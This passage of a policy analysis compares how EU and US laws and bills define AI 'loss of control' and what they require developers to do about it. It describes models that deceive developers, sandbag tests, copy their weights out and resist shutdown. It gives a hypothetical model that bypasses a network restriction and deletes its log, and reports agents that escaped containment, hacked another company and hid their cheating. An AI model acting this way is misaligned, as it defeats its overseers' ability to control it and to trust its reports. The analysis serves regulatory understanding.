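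The wording leaves unclear who does the evading. It could be the model, or a rogue trader who uses the model to hide losses from his managers. Either way, the example required deception or obfuscation, so a model that openly ignored its operators would not have fitted it.

The definition applied to any model that had the ability, or that someone could easily modify to have it, even if nobody had lost control of anything and the developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that people can often retrain a finished model for a few hundred dollars and remove its safeguards in the process.

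The order required red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) and reports to the federal government, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 is narrower. In it, he asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered. The research service sees a shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against outside threats. A model's ability to escape control is therefore no longer a criterion in the main federal order on frontier AI.

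### The late fight over the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by use, which left no obvious place for a model that can be used for almost anything. The Council and Parliament each added rules for such models. In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the most capable ones and proposed codes of conduct instead. They were worried about European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament insisted on binding rules.

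The December compromise gives every provider of a general-purpose model some documentation duties, and gives providers of models with "systemic risk" heavier ones. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The binding definition of systemic risk refers to large-scale effects on things such as health, safety and fundamental rights but doesn't mention control.

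Control comes up only in the explanatory text. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, among them "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration uses the same words. The recital's passages on models that copy themselves or train other models, and on chain reactions that could affect an entire city, closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued on 30 October 2023. The wording evidently came from the diplomacy of autumn 2023 rather than from Asilomar.

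Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital helps identify those risks, though not very precisely. A chatbot that answers in English after a user asked for French has, in some sense, an issue of control. The Act excludes such trivial cases by requiring effects on a large scale.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after about nine months of drafting under independent chairs. The code shares vocabulary with the campaign, and the two are also linked through Bengio, one of the chairs, who had signed the 2023 letter and led the international scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit.

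The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control more clearly than any of the other texts, as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", the definition would still cover a model that obeys the stop command nine times out of ten. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that builds or improves other AI without people.

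The glossary defines deception broadly, to include a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The code also lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, and calls for companies to build sandboxes (closed computing environments) so that a model can't copy itself out.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that loss of control is one of four risks providers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Much of the public argument during the drafting was about what belonged on this list. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. The third, in March 2025, made discrimination and several other risks to fundamental rights optional but kept loss of control compulsory. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission,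 and Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. They objected more to the removal of harms already happening to people than to the inclusion of loss of control.

The chairs had a decent legal answer, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one *specific* to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Loss of control fits that definition better than discrimination does, since only a very capable model could stop people from switching it off, while even a crude scoring program can discriminate against women. The objection that loss of control was speculative is harder to dismiss, at least as things stood in early 2025. The code addresses it with the precautionary principle, which it applies particularly to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. Under the final text, signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they draw up the rest of their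 list, which partly meets the critics' concern but does not make harm to those rights a named risk.

Companies objected mainly to the burden of the code. Meta refused to sign and said the code went beyond the Act, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The chairs, who had written that chapter for perhaps 5 to 15 companies, warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

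A signatory must assess the risk before it puts a model on the market and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the risk again. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign, so those that don't must show by other means that they comply.

### California's SB 53

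California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their report led to SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a "weaker sequel". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

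The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that evades its developer's control but could at worst wreck one company's servers therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

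The law also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Two of the four kinds concern control directly:

- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Nobody has to be hurt, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to elicit it.

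The statute does not define loss of control. Suppose a frontier model running a warehouse robot misreads a camera image and breaks a worker's arm. In everyday speech, someone might well say the company lost control of the robot, as a driver loses control of a car on ice. But the model obeyed every command it was given, and the developer could have stopped it at any moment. The text's only hint is a legislative finding that mentions loss of control after risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". Since loss of control is hardly a malicious use, this suggests that a malfunction can qualify, which would make the warehouse accident reportable.

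In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. This requirement, the most direct way for a regulator to ask about control, isn't in the final law. The committee's September analysis reported that later changes had also limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", so some reporting duties apply only after someone has been harmed.

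One provision does address control before anyone gets hurt. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from a model that circumvents "oversight mechanisms" while the developer is using it internally. Developers must also normally send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. But each developer sets its own thresholds in the framework.

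### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. In the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a reportable "safety incident" needed only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for example from a model's autonomous behaviour, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. But Hochul had negotiated amendments with the legislature that replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

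The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It also leaves loss of control undefined, and its version of the legislative finding omits the examples, so a New York court would lack even the limited guidance they provide in California. New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

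Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definitions and has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which starts in 2028 along with their duty to publish a framework. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as built on one template. Uniform wording makes compliance easier for a company that operates in every state. But it also means that three legislatures have adopted the same undefined term, and none offers a court an alternative reading to compare.

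### Two bills in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with a far wider definition. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is any one of seven things. An AI system may:

1. behave contrary to its instructions or programming;
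2. deviate from rules that people have set;
3. alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
4. operate beyond its intended scope;
5. pursue goals other than the intended ones;
6. subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
7. otherwise behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the seventh mentions harm. A separate term, "scheming behavior", covers deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities.

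Read literally, the definition covers nearly every software bug. The French-speaking chatbot that replies in English counts as a loss-of-control scenario because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. This breadth matters less than it would in California, because the bill does not require anyone to report each occurrence. Instead, every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would estimate how likely such incidents are. A company that skipped the programme could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The broad definition would still make the results hard to use, since a high rate of "loss of control" could reflect either sabotage or sloppy formatting.

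Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much tougher bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the bill's purpose as stopping companies "from building machines humans cannot control". The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence mostly by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A system that humans can control could meet the first half of this definition, and by late 2026 a company would have some trouble proving that its best model did not.

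A proposed federal agency would address control more directly by supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes systems with such capabilities as prohibited outright, but the summary suggests that a developer could keep a model if it removed the capability. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

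### The definitions compared

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What counts | Must harm follow? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked | Evading control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | No | Test the model and report to the government |
| AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | In force, but not binding by itself | "Issues of control"; self-replication | No | None directly; Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
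| EU Code of Practice (2025) | In use; voluntary | Inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; deception as a possible cause | Not for risk assessment; incident reports need harm or a serious breach | Assess and reduce the risk before release; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | Evading control; deceiving the developer; "loss of control", undefined | Injury or death for loss of control; possible mass harm for evasion; increased catastrophic risk for deception | Report incidents within 15 days; large developers publish a framework |
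| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Report within 72 hours; large developers publish a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California | Report within 72 hours; large developers publish a framework and hire auditors |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Bill | Breaking instructions or rules; subverting oversight or shutdown; deception as "scheming" | No, except for unpredictable behaviour | Take part in federal testing before release |
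| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Bill | Human-level ability or the power to disempower humanity; subverting shutdown as a dangerous capability | No | Do not build it; remove dangerous capabilities |

Only the European code explicitly mentions the inability to shut a model down, which is the plainest meaning of "loss of control". The two federal bills come close by referring to subverting shutdown. Readers of the three state laws would have to infer this meaning from the phrases "loss of control" or "evading the control".

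### A workaround that harms nobody

Suppose a software company asks a frontier model to repair a program on a computer with no internet access. The model needs a missing file. It finds a forgotten connection through another machine, downloads the file, finishes the repair and mentions the download in its log. This does no harm, but the model has bypassed a deliberate restriction.

Under the three state laws, this is not an incident, because no one was injured and the log is accurate, so there was no deception. The federal testing bill would classify it as a loss-of-control scenario on several grounds, since the model broke a rule and operated beyond its intended scope. Under the European code, one workaround is evidence about whether people can direct the model reliably, though it doesn't show that they have lost that ability. A provider should therefore consider it in the next risk assessment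 but wouldn't have to report it as a serious incident. Even a *near miss*, which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, goes into a report only as background to an incident that did happen.

Now suppose the model deletes the log entry. It has deceived people to avoid monitoring, which the 2023 order described and the Senate bill calls scheming. In California, the developer must ask whether the deletion shows a materially increased risk of mass death or of a billion dollars in damage. A developer who sees one deleted line about one harmless file will nearly always conclude that it doesn't. Yet a model that hides a trivial action may also hide a serious one, and the trivial cases are the ones people can learn from without serious harm.

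The European and American texts differ most over a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that determine its output, to an outside server. The code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days even if the copy stays inactive. California's provision on stolen or copied weights applies only if someone dies or is injured. The developer might still have to report the copying as deception, but only if the model hid it and the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

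Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to their assignment, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Hugging Face was wronged, but Axios mentions no injuries.

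California's definition makes an exception for exercises "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception may not apply to these facts, because a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether agents deceive their supervisors. The developer could still argue that the attack showed no increase in catastrophic risk. That argument would be weak after a thousand agents had coordinated a break-in, but the law leaves the first judgement to the developer. The European code requires developers to report a serious cyberattack within five days. The developer's better argument there would be that the AI Act excludes research and testing on models not yet on the market.

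Requiring injury keeps an emergency office from being overwhelmed by reports of chatbot misbehavior, which could quickly happen under the Senate bill's definition. But injury is a poor test for this risk, because whether a model evades control is largely independent of whether anyone is hurt the first time. New York's original test, demonstrable evidence of increased risk, was better. A narrower rule could also work, under which developers file a brief report whenever a model conceals its behavior from their monitoring, except in tests meant to provoke concealment, without first having to predict a catastrophe.

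## From overseeing decisions to overseeing developers

Suppose a bank assesses loan applicants with software built on a frontier model, and the software turns a woman down. Data protection law governs the refusal. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will govern the software from December 2027, and Article 55 already governs the company that made the model. The newer rules control something different, but they mostly add to the older ones rather than replace them, even though people often describe this history as a shift of concern from the refusal to the model's maker.

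### Five points of comparison

| | Automated-decision rule | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people oversee | One decision about one person | A high-risk system while it is in use | A model and the company that makes it |
| Who owes the duty | Whoever makes the decision, sometimes including a company that only supplies a score | The provider, for the design; the deployer, for the overseers | The model's developer |
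| Who is protected | The person concerned | Anyone the system could harm | The public at large |
| When it applies | At the decision, and afterwards if the person objects | From design through use | During development, before release and, under some laws, during internal use |
| What failure looks like | Nobody considered the person's case | The overseer misses an error or can't correct it | People can't direct, change or shut down the model |

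The woman can enforce only the data protection rule herself. She knows about the refusal, so she can contest it and ask for a person to review her case. Euronews (2026) describes Article 55 as requiring developers to reduce risks to society at large, so it gives her nothing to claim. A public authority has to enforce that duty.

The duty also falls on a company she has never dealt with. A developer becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, this means making it available in the EU for the first time, commercially or not, for instance as a download or through a cloud service. An American company that sells European software firms access to its model is therefore a provider. It is much less clear whether the company is also the provider of a model it keeps to itself.

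A bank can reverse its refusal of an applicant a month later, though that is late for the applicant, but nobody may be able to retrieve a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers. This is a good reason to impose duties before release, but regulators must then use largely the developer's own tests to judge a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Failures are also harder to see from outside. Refused applicants can compare their experiences, whereas a model that evades monitoring inside a company may leave traces only in that company's logs. The newer laws therefore rely heavily on incident reports and, in some cases, outside evaluators or auditors.

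The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) says the AI Act treats AI as a product and regulates it through product safety. That description fits Article 14 well but Article 55 less well, since much of what can go wrong with a frontier model happens before there is a product to inspect.

### Did frontier models displace decision rights?

The best evidence for displacement comes from 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Most of the high-risk duties would have started the same day, but the EU postponed them. The detailed procedures for the new powers have been in force since 10 August and cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints experts and how it runs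 a case that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Developers now face a working enforcement system, but the bank still has no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer.

But the two dates have separate causes. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The enforcement powers over models were due to start in August 2026 anyway, a year after the duties began to apply, as Tech Policy Press notes. The maximum fine is the same for breaching either set of duties.

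Meanwhile, the courts have expanded data protection rights. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scores, in the same week of December 2023 that negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. The woman can still use her right under Article 22.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain clearly what part an AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on output from one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

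This fills a gap in the GDPR, which gives a specific right to an explanation of the logic involved only when a decision is solely automated. Under Article 86, the bank owes an explanation even if an employee made the decision with the software's help. But the article doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The bank may also struggle to explain a model that another company built. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can use it before December 2027.

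Fears of losing control also predate the frontier laws. They appear in both the 2016 draft of Parliament's robotics resolution and the expert group's 2018 draft guidelines, and IEEE's engineers had proposed review boards for very capable systems. Control before release has a precedent in the 1978 French law, which required public bodies to seek an opinion before processing personal data. Since 2023, binding laws have begun to impose such duties on the developers of the most capable models.

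### The dispute over priorities

As soon as the 2023 pause letter appeared, critics argued that attention to distant risks crowds out present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter concentrated on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Their argument holds even if loss of control is possible, because legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and a risk that sounds like the end of the world can easily take up both.

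There is some evidence of this in policy. During the drafting of the EU's code of practice, discrimination went from a compulsory risk to an optional one, while loss of control stayed compulsory. This is the clearest case because both risks were candidates for the same list. Even there, the displacement was incomplete, since the Commission's August 2026 description of the model rules, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), includes threats to fundamental rights alongside loss of control.

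Staffing figures are weak evidence that work on frontier models has drawn resources away from other oversight. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers began, reported that 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. That is a large team for one subject, but it leaves 100 people for everything else, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The AI Office also mainly oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems and data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. A better test would be whether those authorities have lost staff or money to frontier-model work.

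The European Commission also records a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The meeting shows that the subject had become urgent, but it is weak evidence that overseeing developers was displacing the oversight of decisions, because advising on general-purpose models is the panel's main job.

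Research on public opinion also gives the displacement claim little support. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The result may not apply to legislators, who have fuller agendas than survey participants.

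The opposing view is that checking individual decisions achieves little if nobody can control the system that helps to make them. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member and US government adviser, warned in September 2026 that the company was not on course to make a catastrophic loss of control unlikely enough. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a related concern that people could lose the ability to understand, audit or control AI systems once those systems play a large part in designing their successors.

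This argument holds in the bank example if the model summarises each application and the loan officer reads only the summary. If the model leaves out facts that would favour the applicant, the officer's power to override it does little to protect the applicant. A model that deliberately misled its overseers would defeat the oversight Article 14 requires, even if the officer were careful and well trained.

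The argument doesn't work for an ordinary scoring program, which can't hide anything or resist being switched off. Control over the model also wouldn't necessarily protect the applicant. A perfectly obedient model will discriminate against women if the bank tells it to copy past decisions that did. As more institutions build their software on frontier models, the case for controlling the models gets stronger, but someone still has to check what they are used for. These checks can also help with the larger problem of control, since an officer who compares summaries with the original files might be among the first to notice a model that misleads people.

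### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI reported its incident to both the AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

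Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU AI Office's information requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of. None of this concerns a decision about a person or the screen an overseer uses. Virkkunen still described the aim in the older language of human oversight: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

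By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or be delayed until January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Officially, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' most obvious defence is that the AI Act exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which suggests that the developer must have meant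 to run the test there.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is very narrow and would cover a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, but not one that helps a company build its next product. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, bases this reading partly on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at products.

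Apollo also argues that the Act starts to apply once a company uses a system internally in the EU, even if it never sells the system. But for general-purpose models, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", not to "putting into service" as it does for AI systems. Pistillo, who wrote Apollo's full memorandum, answers that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system, which most internal uses require. Recital 97 partly supports this reading. It exempts certain purely internal uses of ordinary models, but not of models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Pistillo still considers the question open, and a recital alone can't settle it.

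Even if Apollo is right, testing before any internal use remains exempt. The Commission's better argument is that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout a covered model's life, including development before release. An escape during testing could then be evidence of a poor risk assessment, which is roughly the case Stanciuc says officials might make.

This argument is weaker if the model never reached the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". According to Tech Policy Press, the agent ran on two OpenAI models, so the strength of the argument may differ between them. If either was already on the market, Article 2(8) would not protect OpenAI's testing of it.

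If the exemption covers both incidents, the EU's main rules on loss of control may not apply at the stage when a developer knows least about what its model will do. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it expressly mentions internal use. But LawAI cites assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly equipped for incidents like OpenAI's.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to apply from the beginning of a model's development. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November he published a more detailed outline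 for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a proposal that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to develop a new model or wanted to use one internally. A federal agency or licensed auditor would check these assessments and could stage simulated attacks to see whether anyone could steal the model's weights. The government would block development past certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

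The embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company and would oversee the developers as well as the machine. Many other human overseers fail because they lack information, and this access should solve that problem. It wouldn't give the evaluators the power to stop anything, so their value would depend on whether the government acts on what they find. They would also need protection from a company that dislikes their conclusions.

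The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. He says the company may extend the period. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

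Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and illustrates this by supposing that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 12 weeks. Amodei's own recommendation would add about 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay, but only if every leading company followed it.

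The proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). OpenAI was a partial exception. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day and also wanted companies to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They called for preserving "individual agency" along with humanity's control over its future, much as the EU's 2019 guidelines had paired agency with oversight.

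These proposals would not replace decision rights. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also leave consumer protection to the states. An American refused a loan by software built on Anthropic's model would keep any rights she already had, but would not gain a new right to an explanation or a human decision.
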